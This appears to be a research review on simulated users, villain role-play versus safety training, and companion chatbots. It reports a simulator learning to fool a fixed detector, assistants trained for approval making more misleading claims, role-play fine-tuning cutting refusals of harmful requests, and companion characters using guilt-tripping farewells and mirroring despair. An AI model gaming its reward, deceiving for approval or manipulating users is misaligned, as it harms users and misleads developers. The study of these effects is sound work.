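*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated customers with real ones on τ-bench, a test in which an agent uses software tools to handle customers' requests. An agent run by GPT-5.5 succeeded with 63.6% of real users. When three leading assistants played the customers, it succeeded 82.4 to 84.4% of the time, so a company relying on them would have overestimated its agent's success rate by about 20 points. With two small Qwen3.5 models that had not been trained as simulators, the success rate was about 15 points lower than with real users. The simulators trained for the purpose all came within 10.3 points of the human figure.

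Other work on τ-bench has found broadly similar results. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 451 real users with 31 simulators and describes the simulated version as an "easy mode". The simulated users also gave uniformly positive feedback, while real users said when they were dissatisfied.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran retail tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated users made agents look too good on moderately difficult tasks but too bad on the hardest ones. They were the worst substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so a company that tested only with simulated users could miss that its product serves these customers badly.

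### Training against simulated users

A poor simulator can do more damage in training than in testing, because the assistant adapts to it. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) measured this by training copies of one small assistant that differed only in the simulated user they trained with. Each copy held conversations of up to five turns, two other models scored the conversations for helpfulness, and reinforcement learning raised the scores. The researchers then compared each trained copy with the original on WildBench, a set of 1,024 tasks from real users. For some copies, they also ran the comparison with people as the users.

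| Who played the user in training | Wins against the original on WildBench | Wins against the original with people |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant with a persona prompt | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| The same, but with a real user's opening message | 59.9% | not tested |
| The same, with a real opening message and varied personas, such as an impatient user | 61.3% | not tested |
| A model fine-tuned on real users' messages | 68.4% | 58.1% |

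In the human test, 283 people worked on a blog post, a story or a personal statement with two assistants side by side, choosing the better reply at each turn. Training an assistant with an ordinary assistant playing the user had no detectable benefit for these people. In simulation, the same training raised the assistant's score from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 with the simulated user it had trained with, but only from 60.9 to 72.9 with the fine-tuned simulator as the user. Much of what it learned apparently worked only with the simulated user from its training.

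A larger role-playing model didn't help significantly, but a larger fine-tuned simulator did. The choice of simulator mattered most for open-ended work such as creative writing and made no clear difference in maths or coding, where success depends more on getting the right answer than on understanding the user.

The human test may exaggerate the advantage of the fine-tuned simulator. Its training conversations opened with real users' messages, while the role-playing assistant in that comparison wrote its own openings. On WildBench, a real opening message alone raised the win rate from 55.4% to 59.9%. When both simulators had real openings, the fine-tuned one still produced the better assistant, which won 60% of direct comparisons, so the openings explain only part of its lead. All four simulators were built from the same Qwen assistant, so the study shows the value of training on human messages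 but doesn't measure how much damage the earlier assistant training had done.

*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller advantage for fine-tuned simulators. Every training conversation started with a real user's message. The assistant met 28.8% of the requirements on WildBench before training. When the same outside model did the scoring, this rose to 39.8% after training with a role-playing assistant as the user and to 40.6% with a fine-tuned simulator. The researchers also built simulators that privately rate each reply before writing the next message, as a dissatisfied user might do without complaining. Using these ratings as the reward raised the figure to 41.4% and cut the computation by more than half. The assistant and simulators were smaller than those of Suh and colleagues, which may be why the choice of simulator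 mattered less.

Phan and colleagues trained their simulator to show 13 awkward habits of real users, such as withholding their criteria or changing the requirements halfway through. Agents trained against it scored 29.5 on average with nine unfamiliar simulated users, compared with 26.1 for agents trained against GPT-5.5. This suggests that the agents learned skills that generalize beyond the simulator they trained with, but the researchers didn't test them with people.

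### Realism and control

A developer testing whether an assistant can book a particular trip needs a simulated user that asks for that trip. Models trained only to imitate users often go off topic or end the conversation before they have explained the request. According to Gul and colleagues, such omissions can make assistants seem to fail when the simulator is at fault. The maths results for UserLM fit this explanation.

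In October 2026 they released UserLM-2.0, which tries to combine realism with control. They first trained a Llama assistant on real users' messages, then applied reinforcement learning with the reward

quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination)

Quality is 0 if the simulator copies its instructions, repeats itself or slips into the assistant's role, and 1 otherwise. Coverage is the share of the user's requirements that the simulator mentions. The termination score goes up if the simulator ends the chat after mentioning every requirement and down if it leaves early. Naturalness depends on whether a small detector model classifies the simulated conversation as real.

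The researchers had to retrain the detector every 25 steps. When they kept the detector fixed, the simulator soon learned to fool it by writing messages within a narrow range of lengths, and ended up sounding less human than a simulator trained without a naturalness reward.

A conversation counted as valid if it met the quality standard, covered at least 80% of the requirements, ended properly and got past at least one of three detectors.

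| Simulated user | Requirements covered | Passed as human | Valid conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 79.7% | 10.2% | 6.7% |
| UserLM | 64.2% | 50.2% | 13.0% |
| Best earlier simulator | 60.7% | 40.9% | 14.1% |
| UserLM-2.0 | 88.0% | 71.8% | 46.2% |
| Real users | 96.0% | 100% | 80.2% |

This is a big improvement, but fooling one detector out of three is a lenient standard. A detector trained specifically to recognise UserLM-2.0 gave its conversations an average 9.4% chance of being real, compared with 25.3% before reinforcement learning. The extra control seems to have made the conversations less realistic. The simulator also did poorly on complicated requests, and only 12.6% of its conversations were valid when the user had seven requirements.

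Realistic simulated users also raise a safety problem. Naous and colleagues warn that UserLM may produce toxic language more readily than an assistant, because its base model probably had no safety training. Gul and colleagues trained UserLM-2.0 only on conversations that a filter had classified as non-toxic. This filtering makes the simulator safer to release, but presumably worse at imitating the abusive users that developers need to simulate in safety tests.

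### Moloch's Bargain

Training an assistant only to win a simulated person's approval can teach it bad habits, even if the simulated person chooses much as real people do. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small assistants, one from the Qwen family and one from Meta's Llama family, to win over simulated audiences. The assistants wrote sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for candidates for the US Congress, and social media posts about news articles. El and Zou instructed them to stay faithful to the source.

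The assistant wrote two versions of a message about each product, candidate or article. GPT-4o mini then played 20 audience members, each with a short biography, who commented on the versions and chose one. The researchers fine-tuned the assistant on the version that most of the audience chose. In a variant called text feedback, the assistant also learned to predict the audience's comments. Afterwards, GPT-4o checked messages about 1,024 new items for several kinds of harm. The table gives some results for text feedback. A gain of 5.9 points means the trained assistant beat the original 55.9% of the time.

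| Task and model | Gain in win rate | Harm | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 points | Misleading claims | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 points | Misleading claims | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 points | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 points | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 points | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
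| Social media, Llama | 2.4 points | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The paper's summary makes the effect sound larger by reporting relative increases. Its most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is Qwen's increase on social media, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. The summary also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training runs. In the run where sales rose 6.3%, deceptive marketing rose 5.7%.

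The checks were also rather narrow. A message counted as disinformation if it contained a number missing from the source, as when a post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 instead of 78. This test would miss a false claim without numbers and would count a correct figure from outside the source as disinformation.

The results also depended on the audience. Some of the original biographies described film characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. When El and Zou replaced the biographies with demographic profiles, misleading sales claims and populist language still increased on average, but election disinformation did not, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. So there is reasonable evidence that training for approval can make an assistant less honest, but the effect doesn't always occur and its size is uncertain.

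Unrealistic simulation does not explain all of this. Real people preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, almost exactly as the simulated shoppers had predicted. Deception probably wasn't the main reason for their preference. Misleading pitches made up 2.6% of the total, so even if every one had won, they could have raised the win rate by only about 1.3 points. The misleading claims seem to have been mostly a by-product of learning to write more persuasively.

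A more lifelike audience might not have prevented these false claims, because a real shopper who sees only the pitch can't tell that the seller invented the silicone in a watch case. The developer can tell by comparing the pitch with the product description. El and Zou suggest running checks like theirs during training to suppress such claims, but they warn that individual checks can't catch every kind of harm.

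## Playing villains: character against safety training

The assistants in *Moloch's Bargain* learned to mislead people despite instructions to be truthful. Novelists and game designers often have the opposite problem. They want a character who lies convincingly, but the model gives away the character's secrets or writes a shouting match instead. Safety training is a plausible cause, because it rewards honest and harmless text, and a convincing villain's lines are neither. Conversely, training a model to play characters better tends to make it refuse fewer dangerous requests.

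### Scoring 800 characters

*Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Moral RolePlay, a test built from scenes in novels. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the characters into four moral levels and labeled each one with traits such as "loyal" or "cruel". Villains made up only 2.6% of the 54,591 portrayals in the full collection, so the researchers picked 200 characters from each level for the test. Each model tested received a character's profile, a scene and an instruction to perform as an expert actor, then continued the conversation.

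Another language model acted as judge. It listed every point where the character spoke or behaved out of character and rated the severity of each lapse from 1 to 5. The score is

S = 5 − 0.5·D − 0.1·Dₘ + 0.15·T

Here D is the sum of all the severities, Dₘ is the severity of the worst lapse, and T is the number of times the character speaks. The last term adjusts for characters who speak more often having more chances to lapse. A character who speaks five times and has one lapse of severity 4 scores 5 − 2 − 0.4 + 0.75 = 3.35.

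| Moral level | Description | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Paragons | Virtuous and selfless, such as Jean Valjean | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | Well-meaning, with faults or questionable methods | 3.14 |
| Egoists | Self-serving, but not necessarily malicious | 2.71 |
| Villains | Out to harm others, such as Joffrey Baratheon | 2.62 |

Most of the drop occurs between the flawed characters and the egoists. Scores fall only another 0.09 points between selfish and malicious characters. The models therefore seem to start having trouble when characters are selfish, even if they mean no harm. Safety training could explain this, but so could ordinary assistant training, which rewards a model for putting the user first.

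The gap between paragons and villains is 0.59 points, about the deduction for one extra lapse of the mildest kind. The gap is small, but every model did worse on villains. Telling the model that it was the character, rather than that it was playing the character, made almost no difference. Reasoning before answering didn't help either. Among models that can answer with or without reasoning, the average villain score was 2.59 without it and 2.57 with it.

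### Shouting instead of scheming

In one scene, the fairy queen Maeve wants to get into the tower of a suspicious king, Erawan. In the original story, she changes shape and tries to seduce him. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 played both parts, Maeve called Erawan an arrogant fool, and he threatened to send her back in pieces. She also told him where to find a key, information a schemer would have traded for something. In the version by GLM-4.6, a Chinese model, the two kept smiling and probing for weaknesses. The judge rated the total severity of lapses at 16 in Claude's version and 8 in GLM's.

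Yi and colleagues suspect that safety training penalises deceptive language more than plain aggression. That is plausible, since developers specifically train assistants to be honest. But manipulation is also harder to write, because a manipulative character has to spend the whole scene saying one thing while wanting another, whereas an angry one only needs to sound angry.

A high penalty for a trait is poor evidence that training has suppressed it, because loyal characters also had high penalties and developers don't train models to avoid loyalty. The average penalty was 3.74 for loyal villains and 3.43 for loyal paragons, both higher than the 3.33 for cruel villains. Hypocritical and deceitful villains averaged 3.55 and 3.54, which fits the idea that models struggle most with dishonesty, but loyal villains had a higher penalty than either.

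The ranking of models is also hard to interpret. Claude Opus 4.1 came 16th of 18 at playing villains, despite ranking near the top of a public chatbot leaderboard. Yi and colleagues attribute this to the Claude models' strong safety training. But DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max did even worse, and the researchers had no separate measure of how much safety training each model had received. The 18 models also differ in size, training text and writing ability. All of them date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may rank differently.

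### Are villains simply harder to play?

The low scores could have causes other than the safety training of the model playing the part. The judge is also an assistant, so it might mark down nasty behaviour even when it suits the character. Villains might also be harder for any writer to portray.

Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined both possibilities in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*. They wrote detailed profiles of 211 characters, 109 from films, dramas and animations and 102 newly invented, of whom about half were immoral. Five open models played them in scenes with three characters each, and GPT-4o judged the results. Scenes with mostly immoral characters scored 5.9 to 9.2 points lower than the others. Mistral-Small, for example, averaged 29.2 on these scenes and 35.0 on the rest. Whether the characters were famous or invented made much less difference.

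The researchers also rewrote the profiles of good characters to make them bad, keeping personal details such as age and occupation. A large Qwen3 model's average score fell from 38.1 to 15.9. Changing only the characters' goals lowered it to 26.0. The difficulty seems to depend more on a character's values than on who the character is. But the model averaged 29.7 on the original villains, far higher than on the rewritten ones, so the rewriting must have caused problems of its own. For example, giving a famous hero criminal ambitions contradicts what the model has learned about him.

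Three human raters also scored a sample of the scenes on a five-point scale. They gave one Qwen model an average of 3.19 for moral characters and 2.69 for immoral ones, and gave Mistral-Small 3.63 and 3.39. Only one person rated each item, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that the gap doesn't come only from the AI judge.

### Before and after preference training

The best evidence about the cause comes from OLMo-3.1, a newer OLMo model. Jun and colleagues took versions of it from three stages of post-training and had each one play the same characters. In the table, fidelity is how closely the characters match their profiles, and story quality is how natural and engaging the scene is.

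| Latest training stage | Fidelity, mostly moral scenes | Fidelity, mostly immoral scenes | Story quality, mostly immoral scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 15.9 | 13.4 | 26.7 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 16.7 | 7.0 | 40.0 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable problems | 15.2 | 7.6 | 42.7 |

Before preference training, the gap in fidelity between moral and immoral characters was small enough to be due to chance. Preference training almost halved fidelity to immoral characters and slightly improved fidelity to moral ones. The characters were the same before and after, so the general difficulty of writing villains can't explain the change.

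The stories also became much better, and scenes with mostly immoral characters scored higher overall after preference training (17.8) than before it (15.4), despite the loss of fidelity. A reader might therefore prefer the later model's scenes without noticing that the villain's character had changed.

This is good evidence that post-training can damage the portrayal of villains, but it comes from a single model family. It also doesn't isolate the effect of safety training, because people's preferences between answers reflect helpfulness, style and other qualities as well as harmlessness. Any of these could make a villain too pleasant. Supervised fine-tuning may also have had an effect, since the earliest version tested had already been through it.

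*RoleCDE* (2026), a set of dilemmas that pit a character's values against ordinary morality, provides similar evidence. Models usually made the moral choice even when the prompt spelled out the role. They did so about as often on hard dilemmas as on easy ones, which suggests that they were not simply confused by hard cases. Fine-tuning on such dilemmas made them follow the character's values more often.

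Neither Yi and colleagues nor Jun and colleagues tested a base model, and simply comparing one with an assistant could mislead. As in the bargaining games, base models follow instructions less reliably, so one might play a villain badly for that reason alone. *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior* (2025) measured how well the individual sentences in a model's answers fit an assigned persona, on a scale from 0 to 1. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model scored 0.41, and the assistant made from it scored 0.65. It would be fairer to train two copies of a base model on the same instructions and dialogue, adding safety examples for only one. None of these studies did this.

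### Bringing the villain back

If preference training had erased a model's ability to play villains, only more training could restore it. Jun and colleagues found that they could recover much of the ability by changing how the model picks its words. Their method runs the model twice at each step, once with the full profile and once with a cleaned profile that leaves out the character's immoral goals and values. It then exaggerates the difference:

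z = z_full + α(z_full − z_clean)

Here z_full and z_clean are the log probabilities that the model gives a word under the full and cleaned profiles. The researchers set α to 1, so each word's weight is the square of its probability under the full profile, divided by its probability under the cleaned one. Suppose "kneel" has a probability of 10% with the full profile and 5% with the cleaned one, while "hello" has 20% with both. Both words get a weight of 0.20, so "kneel" becomes as likely as "hello" instead of half as likely.

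With this method, the smaller Qwen3 model's fidelity in mostly immoral scenes rose from 6.4 to 14.4, slightly above its score in mostly moral scenes. Mistral-Small's rose from 15.8 to 24.4. Both models could evidently play these characters more faithfully than they did by default. The result also makes it less likely that the judge was marking characters down for being dark, because scores rose when the characters became darker. Human raters also scored the Qwen model's immoral characters higher (2.69 to 3.25), but they saw little change for Mistral-Small (3.39 to 3.47).

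### What role-play fine-tuning does to refusals

Developers who want better characters usually use role-play fine-tuning, which trains a model further on a character's dialogue. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the same Llama 3 assistant separately for each of 95 characters. They scored role-playing with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in the model's reply and a reference reply. Fine-tuning raised the average score from 19.62 to 27.32, while a persona prompt alone raised it only to 21.49.

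The original assistant refused 98.46% of the 520 harmful requests and the average copy refused 74.78%, so the original failed to refuse about 8 requests and the average copy about 131.

The damage varied greatly among the ten characters the researchers examined more closely. The copy trained to play Freddy Krueger, the murderer from *A Nightmare on Elm Street*, refused only 23.5% of harmful requests, and the copy trained to play Gaston, the vain hunter from Disney's *Beauty and the Beast*, refused 44.7%. The copies playing the physicist Stephen Hawking and a dignified Queen Catherine refused 88.9% and 94.0%.

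Even harmless fine-tuning data can weaken a model's safety, so the results for Hawking and Queen Catherine give a rough idea of how much safety is lost when the character is decent. The much larger losses for Krueger and Gaston suggest that the character's nature matters too. But style may explain part of the difference. Gaston boasts in every answer, and a polite refusal sounds nothing like the lines used to train the model to play him.

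Even without fine-tuning, a persona prompt can make a model both less safe and less useful. In *Persistent Personas* (2025), models with only a persona prompt initially answered more unsafe requests than models without one, and they also refused more harmless requests.

### Adding more villains

Freddy Krueger and Queen Catherine differ in many ways besides morality. In *The Rise of Darkness*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) identified 21 villains among the same 95 characters that Zhao and colleagues used. They then varied the villains' share of the lines directly, fine-tuning a Llama 3 model on sets of dialogue in which that share was 0%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% or 50%.

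As the share of villain dialogue rose, the model got steadily worse at safety questions about offensive and biased language, but better at questions about characters' knowledge and style and at predicting how hostile characters behave towards others. A steady trend across six levels of villain dialogue is stronger evidence than a comparison of a few characters. However, the researchers picked the 21 villains partly for their potential to produce biased or harmful content, so this decline in safety is not very surprising.

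The safety questions were multiple choice, so they tested whether the model could recognise unacceptable language. A model could do worse on them without becoming more willing to help with a crime, or become more willing without doing worse. Still, training on narrow sets of bad examples can cause much broader harmful behaviour, known as emergent misalignment, so developers should be careful about training a model on villains' lines if it also serves as an assistant.

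### How SaRFT works

Zhao and colleagues designed a method called SaRFT, for safety-aware role-play fine-tuning, to keep the character while losing fewer refusals. It uses prompts to find the risky parts of a character's dialogue:

1. The researchers set up the assistant in three ways. One has no special prompt and serves as the reference. Another has the character's profile. The last has the profile plus an instruction to be dishonest and disrespectful and to ignore moral and legal limits.
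2. For each training example, with prompt x and reply y, they measure how much more likely the reply becomes under each of the two prompts. The role score is log(p_role(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)), and the safety score is log(p_unsafe(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)). Despite its name, a higher safety score means a riskier reply.
3. They mark an example as risky if its safety score is higher than its role score.
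4. They train on all the examples in the usual way, but add a penalty for moving away from the original assistant on the risky ones.

The training objective is to minimise

L = L_role + λ · KL(p_new ‖ p_original), with the KL term computed only on risky examples

L_role is the usual loss for predicting the character's lines, and λ is the strength of the penalty, which the researchers chose separately for each character. Preference training uses the same kind of penalty to keep a model close to its reference model, but here it applies to only part of the data.

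In step 3, the reference probability cancels because it appears in both scores, so an example counts as risky whenever p_unsafe(y | x) is greater than p_role(y | x). If a line has a probability of 2% under Gaston's profile alone and 3% with the unsafe instruction added, it is risky, however likely the ordinary assistant was to say it. Whether a line counts as risky therefore depends on the character. The method marked 41% of Gaston's dialogue as risky and 40% of Freddy Krueger's, but only 20% of Stephen Hawking's.

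The selection isn't perfect. The unsafe prompt also includes requests for flattery and false information, so it may flag lines that are merely rude or silly. In Gaston's dialogue, the researchers found that the lines marked as risky were harsher and more exaggerated than the others, and some of these lines may be important to his character.

### How much refusal SaRFT kept

The table gives averages for the ten characters, with refusal rates averaged over three sets of harmful requests. "Ordinary" means role-play fine-tuning without SaRFT.

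| Model | Role score, ordinary | Role score, SaRFT | Refusals, original | Refusals, ordinary | Refusals, SaRFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B | 26.6 | 26.9 | 95.1% | 73.0% | 87.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 26.4 | 26.3 | 94.3% | 81.3% | 92.0% |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 28.6 | 28.7 | 98.1% | 91.4% | 95.2% |

SaRFT prevented between 56% and 82% of the loss in refusals that ordinary role-play fine-tuning causes, with almost the same role-play quality. Much of that loss therefore seems avoidable without making the character much worse, at least when word overlap is the measure of quality.

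The penalty improves safety more than the choice of examples does. When the researchers applied it to a random subset of the Llama model's data, the same size as the risky one, refusals rose from 73.0% to 82.9%. Applying it to the risky examples instead added about four more points and raised the role score from 25.6 to 26.9. A developer could therefore get most of the safety benefit without scoring any examples, but the model would play its characters somewhat less well.

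The researchers also compared SaRFT with ROSE, which is almost the reverse of Jun and colleagues' villain-restoring method. ROSE compares the model's word probabilities with those under an unsafe prompt and suppresses the words that the unsafe prompt makes more likely. Applied after ordinary fine-tuning, it brought the Llama model's refusals back to 94.5% but lowered the role score to 23.7, erasing more than half of the gain from fine-tuning.

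The tests covered only models with up to 9 billion parameters, and they are weak evidence of how well those models played villains. ROUGE-L scores a reply by the words it shares with the reference, so a model playing Gaston could score well by using his catchphrases even if it got his motives wrong.

### Depicting harm and enabling it

Tang and colleagues illustrate the central difficulty with two replies from the Joker. In one, he gives detailed instructions for making a bomb, and in the other, he explains his philosophy and why he wants chaos. Both replies are in character and move the story forward, but the first would also help someone build a real bomb.

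A text depicts harm if the harm stays inside the story, and enables harm if it helps or encourages someone to hurt a real person. To distinguish them, one can delete the character's name, jokes and threats and check whether the rest would help anyone do damage. The Joker's instructions would still work, but his philosophy would mostly disappear. This test rightly leaves out the fictional setting, because people also use role-play to get around safeguards, as *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) notes.

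Refusal rates don't capture this distinction well. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o decide only whether each answer explicitly rejected the question. In one test, the user asked what would happen if they gave their mother bleach to drink. The original assistant warned that bleach can kill and urged the user to call emergency services if anyone had swallowed it. This was probably the best possible answer, but it isn't a refusal. The fine-tuned Gaston laughed and boasted that no one drinks like Gaston, which isn't a refusal either, though it contains nothing a poisoner could use. SaRFT's Gaston was both safe and in character, calling the idea ridiculous and then warning that it was dangerous.

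Similar problems appear when models playing Hawking are asked how to make ammunition for a home-made gun. One made a few vague remarks about materials, and another, trained with a different method, listed steps. These two answers score the same if only refusals are counted, although only the second tries to give instructions. SaRFT's Hawking declined flatly, like an ordinary assistant. Another Hawking said that, as a physicist, he knew nothing about firearms, and added that making some of them is illegal. That answer suits a game better than SaRFT's because the character refuses without dropping the role.

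The fall in refusals is still a warning sign. The 520 requests in the main test ask for help with harmful acts, so any answer that helps is dangerous, whoever is supposed to be speaking. But the refusal rate doesn't show how many of the 131 requests the model didn't refuse led to useful help rather than a joke. Researchers would need to score separately whether an answer gives real assistance and whether it fits the character.

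Jun and colleagues came closer to this by using one model to judge fidelity and another, Llama Guard, to flag unsafe content. Their method more than doubled the smaller Qwen3 model's fidelity in mostly immoral scenes. The share of immoral characters' lines that Llama Guard flagged also more than doubled, but only from 0.30% to 0.69%. So a model can depict villains much more faithfully without producing much unsafe text. However, these characters spoke only to other characters run by the same model, and nobody asked them for dangerous instructions. Giving them the 520 harmful requests would be a much harder test.

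A safety method can also limit how a model portrays a character when the portrayal wouldn't help anyone do harm. Tang and colleagues trained models to set targets for safety and role-playing before each reply, based on the character and the question. They then added training on villains' riskiest conversations. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the full method raised a Llama model's average safety score from 0.55 to 0.65 and its role-playing score from 0.59 to 0.63. With a larger Mistral model, safety rose from 0.65 to 0.72 but role-playing fell from 0.67 to 0.64. In one example, a user asks a villain who enjoys chaos whether he feels any remorse, and he replies that he never targets innocent people for fun. The researchers present this as a success, but the reply makes the villain less menacing, and a crueller one wouldn't have helped anyone commit a crime.

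Manipulation is the hardest case because its target may be a real person. Maeve's deception of Erawan has only a fictional victim, but when a character flatters or threatens a user, the same words act on someone real, who may be affected even while knowing that it is a game. A check on single lines can easily miss this. Jun and colleagues acknowledge that their check can't detect persuasion that builds over a long conversation, which is a particular concern with commercial companions.

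## Companion characters and the rules for role-play

A companion chatbot is a character that acts as its user's friend, partner or confidant, often for months. Simulating that role accurately can harm the user. People in close relationships pick up each other's moods, get jealous and sometimes encourage each other's worst ideas, and a character that imitates them well will do the same to a real person.

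### Character.AI

Two former Google engineers founded Character.AI in 2021. Users could create a character from a short description or chat with one of the millions that other people had made. If they disliked a reply, they could swipe for another, and they could rate replies with stars. Swipes and stars show whether a user liked a reply, but people can like replies that aren't good for them. The company earned money from subscriptions and later from advertising, so it benefited when people kept talking.

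The best-known lawsuit concerns Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who died by suicide in 2024. In *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, Harrison Dupré (2026) links his death to a breakdown closely tied to a sexual and romantic relationship with one of the site's characters. His mother sued the company that October, alleging that its product had contributed to his death. Other families later sued too, including the parents of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado.

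In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the mother's claims to proceed. The judge ruled that these claims could succeed if they were true, but did not decide whether they were. The company settled multiple lawsuits in early 2026, so no trial tested the evidence in them. The company still faces investigations by US states and foreign regulators, and private lawsuits alleging that its chatbots pushed children to suicide and self-harm, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

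The company had already announced in October 2025 that under-18s would lose open-ended chats with characters by 25 November. It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). In December it chose Smirks and Pangs, a new company backed by the New York investment firm Octave Advisors, to buy its app, brand and models. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) puts the bid at over $32 million in cash and other consideration. Disney offered another $20 million, partly for a licence to some of the intellectual property. Both deals need court approval, and the court has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

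The main dispute is now over the chat histories. State attorneys general say the data covers more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million that belong to minors. Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that a draft contract contained none of the nine conditions that 39 states and the District of Columbia wanted. The company says no under-18 accounts or associated data will go to the buyer. It can keep that promise only if it knows which users are under 18, and some children lie about their age.

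Neither the bankruptcy nor the sale is evidence that the characters harmed anyone.

### How a character can do harm without a forbidden line

In 2024 Kevin Roose described some of Setzer's chats in *The New York Times*. When the boy mentioned suicidal thoughts, the character told him not to talk like that and said that she would die if she lost him. This reply made a boy in despair responsible for someone else's survival, and it didn't direct him to anyone who could help. A filter for dangerous content wouldn't flag it, because it discourages suicide, and a frightened girlfriend might well say it. Roose reported that Setzer knew the character wasn't a real person, so a clearer label might have made little difference.

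Delusions raise a similar problem. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rules for how its models should behave, includes an example in which a user believes that television newscasters can read their thoughts. In the reply that OpenAI marks as a violation, the model says this makes perfect sense and asks whether it happens more with certain channels. The reply contains no instructions, and it would be a good line for a character in a thriller who shares the user's belief.

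A companion character influences a user through their relationship, so judging its lines outside the role-play leaves out the source of that influence. That test is more useful for a character like the Joker, where it separates a bomb recipe, which would still work outside the story, from his philosophy.

Pretraining could contribute to mirroring because the partner in a hopeless conversation is often hopeless too, and preference training could contribute because people often like agreement. Long emotional conversations can also pull an assistant away from its usual persona. A base model with no safety training might therefore mirror despair at least as readily as a badly trained assistant.

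Breaking character would stop the mirroring, but it can also hurt the user. In 2023 the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play, and many users felt that their companion had become someone else. *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) found that this feeling predicted mourning. A user already in despair could feel a similar loss if a helpline notice suddenly replaced their character. Breaking character would also disrupt role-play for users who are in no danger. If one in 50 despairing messages in role-play came from a user in real danger, a model that broke character every time would spoil 49 stories for each person it reached.

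### Measuring the effects

In *EmoAgent*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) tested popular character-based chatbots with simulated users. A language model played people with depression, delusions or psychosis, and filled in clinical questionnaires before and after talking to a character. The simulated user's mental state got worse in more than 34.4% of the simulations. A second system that monitored the chats and gave the character corrective feedback significantly reduced this share.

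The figure can't be read as a rate for real patients. Simulated users are often too agreeable, so they may too easily become gloomy in response to a gloomy character. Real patients also have lives outside the chat, which could make their state better or worse. The test is more useful for comparing characters or safeguards than for estimating how many people get hurt.

*Illusions of Intimacy* (Chu, Gerard and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 30,000 conversations that users of companion chatbots had shared. The chatbots tended to mirror users' emotions and affirm what they said. Some of the relationships resembled toxic human ones, with manipulation and self-harm. People probably share their strangest or most moving chats, so the collection shows that these patterns occur but not how common they are.

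The clearest experimental evidence comes from *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), which examined 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps. In more than a third of them, the character responded with a manipulative tactic, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting at something they would miss. The researchers then reproduced these tactics in controlled chats with 3,300 US adults. The tactics increased people's activity after saying goodbye, such as sending more messages, by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, explained the effect.

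A company that measured success by messages sent would therefore count an annoyed user as a satisfied one. Clingy farewells are also realistic, since people make each other feel guilty for leaving. But one of the six apps showed no such tactics, so a companion doesn't need them.

These experiments measured minutes of extra chat, and harm from companions would take much longer to develop. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people for four weeks. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, depended on it more and socialized less with other people. The researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation, but participants decided how much to chat, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The study also used ChatGPT, a general assistant that doesn't play a devoted partner by default.

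OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that an update to its general assistant, made with the help of more than 170 mental health experts, cut undesirable replies in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80%. These are OpenAI's own measurements, and they don't cover companion role-play, where an instruction to stay in character pushes the model toward such replies.

### Anthropic's rules

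Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, which the company uses to train its Claude models, encourages Claude to take on other voices and personas. Claude should do so "like a good actor who makes ethical choices about what parts to play", and its own values should stay the same. A business can give Claude another name and personality in its product.

A character's false statements don't count as lies if the user has set up the role-play. Anthropic's honesty rules cover only sincere assertions, meaning statements that Claude presents as true in its own voice. But Claude should "never deny being an AI if it is asked directly and sincerely". Claude can presumably play a Victorian detective who tells a suspect that he is flesh and blood, but it must tell the truth if the user stops playing and wants to know what they are talking to. A sincere question is difficult to distinguish from one asked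 in character, since both might use the same words.

Whatever a business has instructed, Claude should always point users to emergency services or give basic safety information when a life is at risk. Anthropic also wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, so that people return because it is good for them and not out of compulsion. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, it can give that support while helping them find other sources.

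### OpenAI's rules

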